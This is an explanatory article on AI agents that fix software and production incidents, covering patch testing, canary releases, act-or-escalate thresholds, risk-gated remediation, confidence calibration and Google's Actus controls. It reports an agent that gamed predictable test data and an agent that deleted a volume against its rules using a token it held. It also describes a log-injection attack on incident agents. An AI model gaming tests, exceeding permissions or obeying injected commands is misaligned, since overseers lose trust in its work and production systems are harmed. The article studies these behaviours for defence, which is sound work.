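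Having a different author check a patch isn't enough if both authors work from the same incomplete information. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The agent made the store six times faster and passed every correctness test. It had noticed that the test data was predictable, so it regenerated the values on request instead of storing them. Nobody had specified that the store must keep the data users put in it. More reviewing agents with the same requirements and test data could easily have approved the change.

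The separate tester therefore needs its own sources, such as the shop's published promises, the original bug report and recorded customer sessions. It should probably not see the first agent's full reasoning. Liu and Xie (2026) report in *Agentic AI Framework for Web Vulnerability Detection, Mitigation and Patching* that a reviewing agent tended to adopt the framing of the full analysis when it received it, so they gave it a short summary of facts and actions instead.

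Even independent AI-written tests miss many faults. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), generated tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in AI-written programs, even when the model had an explicit description of the intended behaviour. The study included only the hardest faults, so tests should catch a larger share of ordinary mistakes.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) required tests not only to detect a fault but also to accept every correct patch in a sample and reject every incorrect one. According to the audit by Wu and colleagues, the best configuration met this standard on 9.21% of 619 tasks, although it reproduced the original fault on 59.29%. That gap is wide even for a standard this strict, under which one misjudged patch fails the whole task.

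Stricter tests also reject good patches. In one experiment in the same audit, filtering patches with generated tests discarded four fifths of the successful ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that, for 53 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the new tests required details peculiar to the developers' own fix. After those tests were corrected, the strengthened set still rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete.

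### A staged workflow and a single agent on PatchEval

If separate authors help, a workflow that divides the repair between agents should beat one agent working alone. Liu and Xie tested this on PatchEval, a collection of 1,000 publicly reported vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python projects. In *PATCHEVAL*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a sandbox for 230 of them, which Liu and Xie call "runtime-validated". For these cases, the evaluator runs the patched program in its sandbox, not on a live service, and checks that the original attack fails and any functional tests pass. Without a sandbox, an evaluator has to read the patch or compare its text with the developers' fix, and a patch can look very similar to that fix without fixing the vulnerability.

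In Liu and Xie's staged workflow, one agent analyses the vulnerability, a second writes the patch, and a third reviews it and can send it back once. For comparison, a single agent does all three steps itself. Both used DeepSeek V4 Pro, and neither saw test results. The staged workflow repaired 78 of the 230 vulnerabilities, and the single agent 73. The best result in the original 2025 paper was 53.

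The staged workflow repaired 78 cases and the single agent repaired 73, which is weak evidence for staging. Both methods repaired 66 of the same cases, only the staged workflow repaired another 12, and only the single agent repaired another 7. If neither method were better, a split of those 19 cases at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. The staged workflow also cost 51% more per case.

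The reviewing agent sent back 46 patches, 39 of which failed the tests, so its objections were usually right. The second attempt fixed only 3 of the failing patches and broke one that had been working. The reviewer asked for no change in the other 184 cases, but Liu and Xie's totals imply that only 69 of those patches passed, so it let 115 failures through. Asking the agent that wrote the patches to check its own work more thoroughly didn't help either. It repaired 73 cases with the extra check and 76 without it.

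Some of those failures may be due to faulty tests. Liu and Xie found 22 cases with unreliable tests, many of which called functions that didn't exist in the project. In another case, the staged workflow added a permission check to block an unauthorised action, but the patch failed because the test passed only if the program discarded the requested operation. Even if all 22 cases with unreliable tests were counted as successes, the staged workflow would have repaired fewer than half of the vulnerabilities.

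### Atlassian and Snowflake

Two companies have built workflows in which agents prepare a fix and the evidence for it, and a person decides whether to release it. The software company Atlassian uses its workflow for routine security updates. A dispatcher program searches the ticket queue before the working day begins, groups tickets that need the same update, and leaves unsuitable ones for people. A coding agent then updates the affected package, runs the full build and test suite, and opens a pull request (a proposed change) for colleagues to review. If a test fails or the case doesn't fit a known pattern, the agent stops and reports why.

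An engineer reads the change and decides whether to merge it. After deployment, a third program, the closer, checks that the live version contains the fix before sending the ticket for a security scan. This check is easy to forget, but it matters because a merged patch gives no protection until it is running.

In three months, one Atlassian team resolved more than 120 vulnerabilities this way and merged more than 55 pull requests from the agent. Of those pull requests, 95% needed no rework and had no failed tests. That percentage covers only merged changes, so it excludes runs that stopped and proposals that engineers rejected. The work also suits automation particularly well, because the ticket usually names the safe version to install.

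Snowflake, a data company, gives its agent a broader job. When one of its internal data pipelines fails, the agent reads the logs and code, looks for the cause, tests a fix and opens a pull request. This takes an average of 16 minutes from when the failure is detected. The team merged hundreds of these pull requests over five months, but Snowflake doesn't report how many proposals its reviewers rejected or how many merged fixes later failed. Both companies also sell the tools they describe, so their accounts are stronger evidence that the arrangement is workable than that the fixes are correct.

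This arrangement depends on people having time to read the changes. Atlassian's 55 pull requests in three months average less than one per working day. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that human code review can't keep pace with machine-written code in general, especially at companies that aim to quadruple their productivity. A reviewer with forty patches to approve in a morning will probably rely on the test results, including tests that would have passed without the patch.

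### Canary releases

A canary release runs the new version on a small share of machines or traffic first and compares its results with the old version's. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other organisations, describes its release process in *Code Orange* (2025). A new version goes first to Cloudflare's own employees, then to a growing percentage of customers, starting with those on the free plan. Each team decides in advance which metrics indicate failure, and the system automatically reverts the release if a stage fails.

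The size of a canary determines which faults it can detect. Suppose 0.5% of checkout requests normally fail, and a bad patch would double this to 1%. The number of requests needed in each group, old and new, is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.005 and *p*₂ is 0.01. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, so a harmless patch causes a false alarm 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test catches a real doubling of errors 80% of the time. The result is about 4,700 requests in each group, which takes about 8 minutes at 10 requests a second.

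During those 8 minutes, the bad patch causes about 24 extra failures. If each of the shop's 20 replicas handles 10 requests a second, releasing the patch to all of them would cause about 470. But the test still misses one in five real doublings. It can also raise false alarms, and a system that checks ten independent metrics at 95% confidence will raise at least one for 40% of harmless patches.

Rare faults need much larger canaries. If a fault affects a fraction *p* of requests, the chance that *n* requests all escape it is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to equal 0.05:

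*e*^(−*np*) = 0.05, so *np* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *n* ≈ 3/*p*

A test needs about 3N requests to have a 95% chance of triggering a fault that affects 1 request in N, which statisticians call the rule of three. Detecting a fault that affects 1 request in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 requests, or just over 8 hours at 10 a second. After 4,700 requests without a particular kind of failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 request in 1,600.

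A rare fault that occurs once during the test may go unnoticed, because at the normal error rate those 300,000 requests would also include about 1,500 ordinary failures. The new failure will stand out only if it looks different, for example by producing an error message that the old version never did.

More traffic doesn't help reveal faults that take time to appear. The original checkout leak took hours to slow the service, so the leaking release could easily have passed an 8-minute canary. The cart patch would pass too, because no cart can be idle for ten minutes in an 8-minute trial. Engineers can catch some slow faults earlier by watching for trends, such as a steady rise in memory use from the start. Other faults appear only on certain dates, such as one in the month-end accounts, and no reasonable canary will last long enough to find them.

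The canary replica has to be compared with a freshly started replica of the old version. A replica that has just started uses little memory, so even if the patch does nothing, the canary will look healthier than old replicas that have been leaking memory all day.

A small canary can also hide a load problem. If the patch doubles each replica's database queries, patching one replica out of 20 raises the total by only 5%, which the database may handle. Patching all 20 doubles the total. This is a good reason to increase the share of patched replicas in several steps and watch the shared database at each one.

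### When there seems to be no time

A canary is worth running even during an outage, when engineers are most tempted to skip it because every minute of testing leaves customers with the fault. Confirming that a patch ends a severe fault takes far less time than detecting subtle new damage. If a fifth of payments are failing and the patch does nothing, 14 payments in a row will succeed only about 4% of the time. A canary can therefore show within seconds that the patch is probably working, and it can reveal just as quickly that a patch crashes every request. If the patch seems to work, engineers can release it in larger steps than usual and keep looking for rarer problems as it spreads.

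Security patches create a different pressure, because attackers may be exploiting the vulnerability while the canary runs, and the telemetry may look normal throughout. Cloudflare faced this on 5 December 2025, just after a critical vulnerability became public in React, a widely used framework for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare holds part of each incoming request in memory to check it for attacks. To protect more of its customers, it began increasing that amount from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

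Cloudflare released this change gradually. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customer traffic, so they turned it off. They made this second change through the global configuration system, which sends every change to the whole network within seconds rather than gradually.

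Cloudflare's engineers followed the standard procedure for switching off a rule. The company had used it many times, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it then try to read the results the rule would have produced. Those results didn't exist, so the program failed with an error.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Websites that used both Cloudflare's older proxy software and its standard set of security rules returned errors for almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50, engineers reverted the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal a minute later.

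Even a tiny canary would probably have caught this. On a server with the average mix of traffic, ten requests would have included at least one failure about 96% of the time. A first stage limited to employees might have missed it, though, because the fault appeared only on sites with both the old proxy and the standard rules. The canary has to include the configurations that customers use.

In its follow-up, Cloudflare attributes the haste to the need to get ahead of attackers. That explains why the company was changing its defences that morning, but not why this change had to be instantaneous. Cloudflare released the urgent change, the larger memory limit, gradually. Turning off an unused tool could have waited, but it went out at once because the configuration system released every change that way, and because a change to a test tool presumably looked too harmless to need a trial.

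An instant configuration change had already caused a longer outage at Cloudflare on 18 November, and the company was building staged releases for configuration when the second outage happened. It planned to finish them by the end of March 2026, with the same health checks and automatic reversal that its software releases had.

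## Choosing between acting, waiting and asking a person

A canary or a simulation can show that a fix will probably work, but the decision to run it also depends on what success would save, what damage failure would do, and what would happen if the agent left the fault to somebody else. A 90% chance of success may be plenty for clearing a cache but far too little for restarting a database.

### The expected-cost rule

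Suppose the agent could roll back the leaking checkout release. If the rollback works, the outage will be 30 minutes shorter than if nobody acted. If it does harm, perhaps because the old version can't read data written by the new one, the outage will be 120 minutes longer. The agent could instead page an engineer, who would start later and shorten the outage by 20 minutes.

Let *p* be the chance that the rollback works. On average, acting saves

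30*p* − 120(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 120 minutes.

This exceeds the engineer's 20 minutes only if *p* is above 140/150, or about 93%. An agent that is 90% sure should therefore ask. Acting would save 15 minutes on average, which is better than doing nothing but less than the 20 minutes saved by paging the engineer.

If the agent can undo the rollback so quickly that a bad one adds only 5 minutes, acting saves 35*p* − 5 minutes on average. The threshold for acting then falls to 25/35, or about 71%, because a mistake adds less time, even though the agent's diagnosis is no better than before.

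In general, if a working fix saves *S* minutes, a person would save *H* and a harmful fix adds *L*, the agent should act when

*p* > (*H* + *L*) / (*S* + *L*).

| Situation | Person saves | Harmful fix adds | Act if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer available, no quick undo | 20 min | 120 min | 93% |
| Engineer available, quick undo | 20 min | 5 min | 71% |
| Nobody available, no quick undo | 0 min | 120 min | 80% |
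| Nobody available, quick undo | 0 min | 5 min | 14% |

In this example, a quick undo lowers the bar more than the absence of an engineer does. (The threshold of 0.6 that Cai and colleagues use in GuardedAct isn't comparable with these figures, because it applies to a harm score and not to a chance of success.)

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that a rule of this kind gives the lowest expected cost if the agent's probabilities are accurate. They measure costs relative to the best outcome, a correct automatic decision, and get a threshold of 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error). In the first row, asking adds 10 minutes compared with a working fix and an error adds 150, so the threshold is again 1 − 10/150, or 93%.

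The idea is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking and going ahead. Doing nothing was best below a lower threshold of probability, going ahead was best above a higher one, and asking was best in between. Both thresholds depended on the circumstances. For example, an unwanted calendar window was worse for a user absorbed in other work, so LookOut needed a higher probability before opening one.

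A remediation agent also needs the lower threshold, because an alert can be a false alarm. If waking an engineer for nothing is as bad as 4 minutes of outage, paging one is worthwhile only when the alert has more than a one-in-six chance of being real.

### What the rule assumes

The calculation above allows only two outcomes, but many failed fixes do nothing. Suppose a rollback has an 80% chance of working, a 15% chance of no effect and a 5% chance of doing harm. It saves 24 − 6 = 18 minutes on average, almost as much as the engineer would save. Counting the whole 20% chance of failure as harmful would reduce the calculated saving to zero.

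The rule also leaves out what the agent can do after a failed first attempt. If the rollback can be undone quickly, the agent could try it, reverse it after 5 minutes if it fails, and then page the engineer, who would still save a net 15 minutes. Acting first is then better than asking first whenever *p* is above one third. This holds only if the failed attempt doesn't make the engineer's job harder, as a restart could by wiping the evidence of the leak.

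Some harms, such as lost orders and leaked card details, have no obvious equivalent in minutes of downtime. Many small savings can also outweigh a rare disaster in an average, but an operator may still not accept the risk of that disaster.

The most troublesome assumption is that somebody knows *p*. An operator can estimate it from the record of the same fix for the same fault, but showing that *p* clears a high bar takes a long record. A fix that works 93% of the time will succeed 44 times in a row about 5% of the time, so an operator needs 44 successes without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 93%. For the 71% bar, 9 are enough, but few services have the same leak 44 times. The record is also selective, because engineers presumably used the fix only where it looked suitable.

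Published results are a poor substitute. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of operations agents, found fairly strong evidence on agents that read and diagnose but much less on agents that change anything. In tests by Clark and colleagues, agents with a correct diagnosis ended the failure in 68% to 89% of runs. If those rates applied to the checkout, none would meet the 93% threshold, though most would exceed 71%.

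The operator also cannot judge a fix by how likely the diagnosis is to be right. *ARGUS* named the correct cause in all ten of its test scenarios. The six on-call engineers its developers interviewed trusted the diagnoses but doubted the recommended fixes.

### When to wait

Waiting makes sense if new evidence could change the decision. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that rolling back the release would fix the leak. Rolling back at once would save no time on average, while paging the engineer would save 20 minutes, so without more evidence the agent should page. Now suppose a memory probe could show whether the diagnosis is right. In the 80% of cases where the probe confirms it, the agent rolls back and saves 30 minutes. In the rest, it pages the engineer and saves 20. The average saving is 28 minutes, 8 more than paging at once, so the probe is worth running if it takes less than 8 minutes.

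A less reliable probe is worth less. If it is right nine times out of ten, whichever answer is correct, the same calculation makes it worth 4.4 minutes. A probe is worth nothing if the agent would page the engineer whatever the result.

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Value of Information* to decide when a language model should stop asking its user questions. The model lists possible answers, estimates how likely each is, and works out how much better its final choice would be on average if it asked. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty to each question, but in an outage, a growing queue can make the tenth minute of waiting much more harmful than the first.

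The agent can often page the engineer and run the probe at the same time, instead of choosing between them. If the engineer needs five minutes to reach a computer, a four-minute probe adds no delay for customers.

Doing nothing should also be one of the agent's options. In live tests by Tian and colleagues, 7 of 19 combinations of method and model left users worse off on average than taking no action. One of the seven was a runbook, a fixed list of responses with no language model, which raised the damage to 111% of the no-action level. The model mattered as much as the method. With one simple agent, damage was 150.5% of the no-action level using Kimi K2.5 and 93.5% using GPT-5.6 Luna.

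### Remediation with a limit on failures

The expected-cost rule requires somebody to price every harm in minutes. Dai and colleagues avoid this by setting a limit on how often the agent may get a fix wrong. At each step, their agent can execute one of 12 repairs, escalate, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. A repair that resolves the incident earns one point. A partial repair or an escalation earns none, and a repair that fails or makes things worse loses points. The agent must

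maximise E[Σ γ*ᵗ r*] subject to E[Σ γ*ᵗ c*] ≤ ε.

Here *r* is the number of points earned at step *t*, and *c* is 1 for a false remediation and 0 otherwise. E is the expected value, γ makes later steps count for less, and ε is the operator's limit, normally 0.10. This is a constrained Markov decision process.

An operator can probably set a limit on false remediations, such as "no more than one in ten", more easily than put a price on a corrupted order. But this limit counts every false remediation equally, whether it clears a cache to no effect or corrupts the payment database with a restart. Dai and colleagues therefore add a second check of what each action could do.

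That check gives every proposed repair three scores:

- **Blast radius** is the predicted share of services whose health would get worse within 60 seconds. Software estimates it by spreading the effect of the action along the dependency graph, using weights learned from past actions. All services count equally, whereas GuardedAct weights them by traffic.
- **Irreversibility** is 1 minus the predicted chance of undoing the action within a set time.
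- **Uncertainty** measures disagreement. Five models, each trained on a different random sample of past incidents, predict the outcome, and the score is their average distance from the group's mean prediction.

The uncertainty score should rise for an unfamiliar fault, because the five models' shared training data contains few similar cases. But the score won't reveal a mistake that all five learned from the same misleading records.

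### Why one score misleads

Dai and colleagues give the example of two repairs, restarting a database and clearing a cache, that each have a 70% chance of success. A single risk score would separate them, because the restart has a larger blast radius and is harder to undo. But averaging several risks into one score can hide a serious risk when the others are tolerable. In another of their examples, a network fault cuts off a payment service. Restarting the service matches the fault best, and both a runbook and another learned method select it, but it could corrupt payments in progress and disturb six other services. The restart scores 0.52 for blast radius, 0.59 for irreversibility and 0.38 for uncertainty. The agent rejects it because the limit on irreversibility in that situation is 0.55. The average of the three scores is 0.50, which would have passed the same limit.

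The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the three scores for every proposed repair. The alternative to the restart, draining the service's connections, scores 0.21, 0.12 and 0.31.
2. Reject any repair that exceeds a limit on any score. The restart drops out.
3. Rank the remaining repairs by how well they are likely to turn out. Draining comes first.
4. Compare the best repair with the estimated benefit of escalating. Draining wins, the agent executes it, and the incident ends in 52 seconds.

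If no repair passes the second step, the agent escalates or waits. Its choice therefore depends heavily on the limits, which vary with the situation, and Dai and colleagues don't explain how they set them. The restart failed by only 0.04, so it would have passed if the limit on irreversibility had been 0.60.

### Learning without experimenting

The agent learns which repairs are dangerous from records of past incidents, because it can't try them on a live shop. Each record contains the state of the system, the action somebody chose and the result.

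The ranking in the third step combines two estimates. The first, which makes up 60% of the ranking, comes from the eight past incidents most similar to the current one, with closer matches counting for more. The second comes from a model trained on the whole record to predict the long-run value of each action.

A model that learns from records can overrate an action that engineers rarely tried, and choose it often, because the records may contain no failures for it. To counter this, Dai and colleagues use conservative Q-learning, a training method that lowers the estimated value of actions the records seldom contain. Without it, the false remediation rate in their tests rose from 11.2% to 14.1%.

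Training also penalizes false remediations to keep their rate within the limit. The penalty grows while the rate is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. However, the printed algorithm calculates the rate from the recorded decisions, which the agent in training cannot change, so the penalty would not influence the agent's behavior. The actual code presumably adjusts for the agent's own choices, because the measured rate does change when the limit does.

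A separate component estimates the benefit of escalating, based on the incident's severity, the service's importance, confidence in the diagnosis and how busy the on-call engineers are.

### The test

Dai and colleagues ran Train Ticket, which has 41 services, and injected 11 types of fault, such as memory pressure, lost packets and DNS errors. They tried each action in an isolated copy, which they reset afterwards. This gave 8,320 decision records from 1,664 injected faults, 15% of which they kept for the final test.

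| Method | Success | False remediation | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Full method, 10% limit | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Full method, 5% limit | 80.3% | 7.8% | 48.2% |
| Full method, 20% limit | 76.8% | 16.2% | 18.4% |
| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| No risk filter | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |

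The full method has a much lower rate of false remediation than the runbook or the ungated language model, but it still exceeds the limit it is given. The rate was 11.2% with a limit of 10%, and 7.8% with a limit of 5%. Lowering the limit therefore reduces the rate, but doesn't guarantee that the rate stays below the limit. Interpolation between these two results suggests that an operator who wanted an actual rate of 10% would have to set the limit to roughly 8%.

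There is no mathematical guarantee either. Dai and colleagues show that the rate in use stays below the limit plus two error terms, one for mistakes in the learned values and one for the limited number of records. This holds only if the past data cover the situations the agent will meet and the actions it will take. A company that has just moved to a new database, for example, has no past data on how that database fails. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this coverage in practice and that their argument isn't a formal guarantee.

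Coverage was also unusually good in the test, because the recorded decisions came from a simulated operator who picked an action at random a quarter of the time. Real engineers don't choose actions at random, so their records would contain fewer bad choices and give the agent less evidence about which actions to avoid.

The success rate includes incidents that a person resolved after an escalation, and Dai and colleagues don't report these separately. If people resolved every case they received, the agent's own choices succeeded in 42.1% of all decisions, or about 66% of those it didn't escalate. The runbook achieved 76.1% without help. The agent's rate is higher if people sometimes failed, but its 2.5-point advantage over the runbook can't be attributed to its choice of repairs.

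It is also unclear whether the 11.2% is a share of all decisions or only of executed fixes. If it is a share of all decisions, at least 17.6% of the fixes the agent executed went wrong, which is barely better than the runbook, and most of the improvement came from handing cases to a person. If it is a share of executed fixes, the agent chose better. The second reading seems more likely, because under the first, the method in the same paper that escalated 49.5% of decisions would have gone wrong in at least 27% of the fixes it ran, a higher rate than the ungated language model's.

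The results give little support to keeping three separate scores. Dai and colleagues point out that combining them into one raises false remediation from 11.2% to 15.2%, but the combined version also escalated less than half as often. The full method at the 20% limit is a fairer comparison because it escalated at a similar rate. The combined score did slightly better than that version, with fewer escalations, fewer false remediations and the same success rate. The argument for separate limits still makes sense for rare, irreversible actions, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

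A repair counted as successful if the metrics recovered within 60 seconds, so restarting the leaking checkout service would pass every time, even though it wouldn't fix the leak.

The agent also asks for less help when engineers are busy. On a scale where 1 is the heaviest on-call load, it escalated 27.8% of decisions at 0.5 and 2.8% at 0.8. The expected-cost rule supports some of this drop, since asking a busy engineer saves fewer minutes. But in the checkout example, the threshold for acting never falls below 80% for a fix that can't be undone quickly. Large, unfamiliar outages are also what make on-call engineers busy. Dai and colleagues don't report how often fixes went wrong at each load.

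### Can a model's stated confidence be trusted?

The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model for one. *ARGUS* abandoned this approach. Researchers had recognized the difficulty by 2023, when *PACE-LM* proposed using GPT-4 in a separate step to estimate how much engineers could trust a diagnostic system's suggested cause for a cloud incident.

Agents are usually overconfident about long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked each model to review the finished patches and estimate the chance that they were correct.

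| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Those models are several generations old, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered questions with about 98% confidence but got about 82% of them right, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two GPT-6 models were overconfident by 16 and 18 percentage points.

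A gap this large matters when the threshold for acting is high. An agent that states 98% when the true probability is 82% will clear the 93% threshold and roll back the checkout. That saves 3 minutes on average, while paging the engineer would have saved 20. If the rollback can be undone quickly, acting at a true 82% saves 23.7 minutes on average, so the overconfident agent still makes the right choice. A quick undo therefore lowers the threshold and reduces the harm from errors in the probability.

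A model's overconfidence varies by task, so an operator can't measure it once and apply the same correction everywhere. GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 points too confident when answering questions, but had a calibration gap of only 0.1 points when spotting AI-generated portraits in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Across the main group of models in *Decision Models as Judges*, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model only 15%. An operator can therefore infer little about a model's calibration on rollbacks from its calibration on hallucination tests or portraits.

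*Blind Spots* (2026) is probably the closest match to operations work, because its agents carried out tasks by typing commands in a terminal. Before starting, every model overestimated its chance of success, by 13 to 41 points. On the harder set of tasks, the models' estimates fell by less than their success rates did. Agents are therefore likely to overestimate their chances most on difficult incidents.

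An agent's confidence partway through a task is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks were 77% confident of success on average, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues found that two of their models usually became less confident as they worked, but about equally so on tasks they went on to complete and tasks they failed.

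Overconfident estimates can still be useful if they rank cases correctly, because an operator can compare past estimates with results and correct the scale. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than chance. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to predict which of 87 open mathematical problems it could resolve, and its predictions scored 71% on this measure. The estimates for finished patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study scored only 51% to 58%. Correcting those estimates would move nearly all of them close to the average success rate of 22% to 35%, and the agent would escalate everything.

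The wording of the request also affects how confident an agent is in a patch. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the patch was correct, the share of failing patches that it gave a 70% or higher chance of being correct fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, its estimate dropped from 85% to 25% because it noticed that another part of the program would discard the new data. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches alike, which reduced its overconfidence but didn't make it better at ranking good patches above bad ones.

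Training can help more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating probabilities that matched the outcomes of its attempts at simulated household tasks. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 42 points to under 12. The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A remediation agent trained this way might know that it handles memory leaks badly but not notice that a particular rollback is going wrong.

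An accurate probability doesn't ensure a sensible decision if the model also chooses how high that probability must be before it acts. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a stated accuracy for each decision, in areas such as loan approval and content moderation, and measured how high it had to be before the models acted more often than they escalated. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. An operator who switched between the two would change how much risk the agent takes, even if every setting stayed the same.

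They then told the models that an error was four times as bad as an escalation, which puts the best threshold for acting at 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 64.7% of cases at first, 75.8% when given this ratio, and 87.1% when it also reasoned for longer. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B reached 100%, but fell to about 84% when the researchers withheld the accuracy figure and the model made one up. Comparing a probability with a threshold takes one line of ordinary code, so there is little reason to use a language model for it.

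### Holding back when the evidence is weak

A system can also decide when to hold back without relying on a model's stated confidence. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which identifies the cable or switch that caused an incident in Microsoft Azure's data-centre networks. Its predecessors added up weighted evidence and selected the component with the highest total. Something in a large network is always slightly faulty, so they always identified a cause, and their false positive rate was 18% to 22%.

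CoreSec gives each source of evidence a fixed role. Some sources can decide the case alone, some must agree with the rest, and some are only supporting. If essential evidence is missing or too old, CoreSec abstains. For example, before concluding that a server's cable is faulty, it needs a recent report from the server's network card on whether the link has lost its signal.

CoreSec's false positives fell below 1% over three years and more than 700,000 incidents. Its abstentions also fell, from 10% at first to 1.5% in the latest six months, so its accuracy doesn't come from refusing every hard case. But CoreSec only diagnoses, and its network has thousands of components of the same few kinds. Writing such rules for a shop's 41 dissimilar services would take much more work per service.

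Disagreement between a model's own suggestions can serve as another warning. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, ask a model for several ways to recover from a cyberattack and have it predict the remaining recovery time after each. They turn the spread of the predictions into a consistency score,

λ = exp(−β × variance),

where β sets how quickly disagreement lowers the score. With β = 0.01, predictions of 9, 10 and 11 minutes score 0.99, while predictions of 5, 10 and 30 minutes score 0.31. If the score is too low, the system doesn't act. It tries the most promising suggestion in a digital twin or asks an expert, gives the result to the model and requests new suggestions.

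Hammar and colleagues collect past cases in which the model's preferred action was useless or harmful, then set the cut-off high enough to stop, say, 95% of them. They can prove that a new bad action then has at most a 5% chance of getting through. The 5% limit requires at least 19 of these past cases, because with fewer, the only cut-off that guarantees it blocks every action.

The proof requires new incidents to come from the same distribution as the old ones, which is similar to Dai and colleagues' assumption about coverage. It also does not show how many good actions the cut-off blocks. A model that has misdiagnosed the checkout leak may suggest five versions of the same wrong fix, predict ten minutes for each, and receive a perfect consistency score.

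## Who or what may let a fix through

A threshold for acting offers no protection if the agent can run its command without meeting it. The written rules for PocketOS's agent prohibited destructive commands, but the agent had a working token and used it to delete the volume. The component that proposes a fix should therefore not be able to execute it.

One reason is that agents read text that anyone could have written. Slides that USENIX published from a 2026 reliability conference describe an attack in which someone gets an application to write a malicious command to its log. When an incident starts, the agent reads the log and runs the command. If the agent can only submit requests, the log may still mislead it, but its request then goes to a program that hasn't read the log. Engineers can also test such a program far more thoroughly than a language model, which may give different answers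 to the same question.

### Google's actuation system

Google's AI Operator investigates an incident and selects a mitigation, but it can't run the tools that change production. It sends its request to a separate system called Actus, which keeps a list of the available tools and turns the request into an exact plan. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe what Actus does before it executes anything:

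1. It performs a dry run of the plan. Google requires every tool that agents use to support one.
2. It confirms that the action targets an open incident.
3. It looks for other actions that are already under way.
4. It assesses how risky the action is in the current state of production.

If the agent requests to act alone but the risk score is high or production looks abnormal, Actus holds the plan for an engineer to approve. After the plan runs, Actus queries the infrastructure to check whether the mitigation worked, rather than relying on the agent's own summary.

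A check for an open incident would probably have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, where the agent was doing routine work and nobody had reported an outage. The check gives little protection if the agent can open incidents itself, so the incident has to come from an alert or a person.

Google also requires that no single tool underneath Actus can take down production, whoever calls it. For example, an agent has to request a site drain through the control system, which checks spare capacity and enforces global rate limits. It can't drain the site by running a script.

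Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how Actus calculates its risk score or how often it turns an automatic request into one that needs approval. The frequency matters because production is abnormal during a large outage, so requests that would normally run unattended could all reach the on-call engineers together, when they have least time to read them.

### Google's autonomy levels

Google grades its agents on a five-level scale, according to which parts of the work a person still does.

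| Level | Investigates | Approves | Executes | Reported use at Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Work without an agent |
| L1, assisted | Software | Person | Person | Suggested causes, investigation dashboards |
| L2, partial | Software | Person | Software | AI Operator, for critical operations |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software, for specific bounded actions | AI Operator, in minor incidents |
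| L4, full | Software | Software | Software, including further attempts if a fix fails | None reported |

An agent that changes production starts at L2. It moves to L3 only for a particular kind of incident, after its proposals have matched engineer-verified responses often enough to be statistically significant. A good record on restarting failed jobs therefore doesn't entitle it to roll back releases on its own.

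The boundary between L3 and L4 is less clear than it appears in the table. Google defines L4 partly by the ability to try something else when the first fix fails. Google places AI Operator at L2 and L3, but it already investigates again and forms a new plan after a failed mitigation.

### Microsoft's run modes

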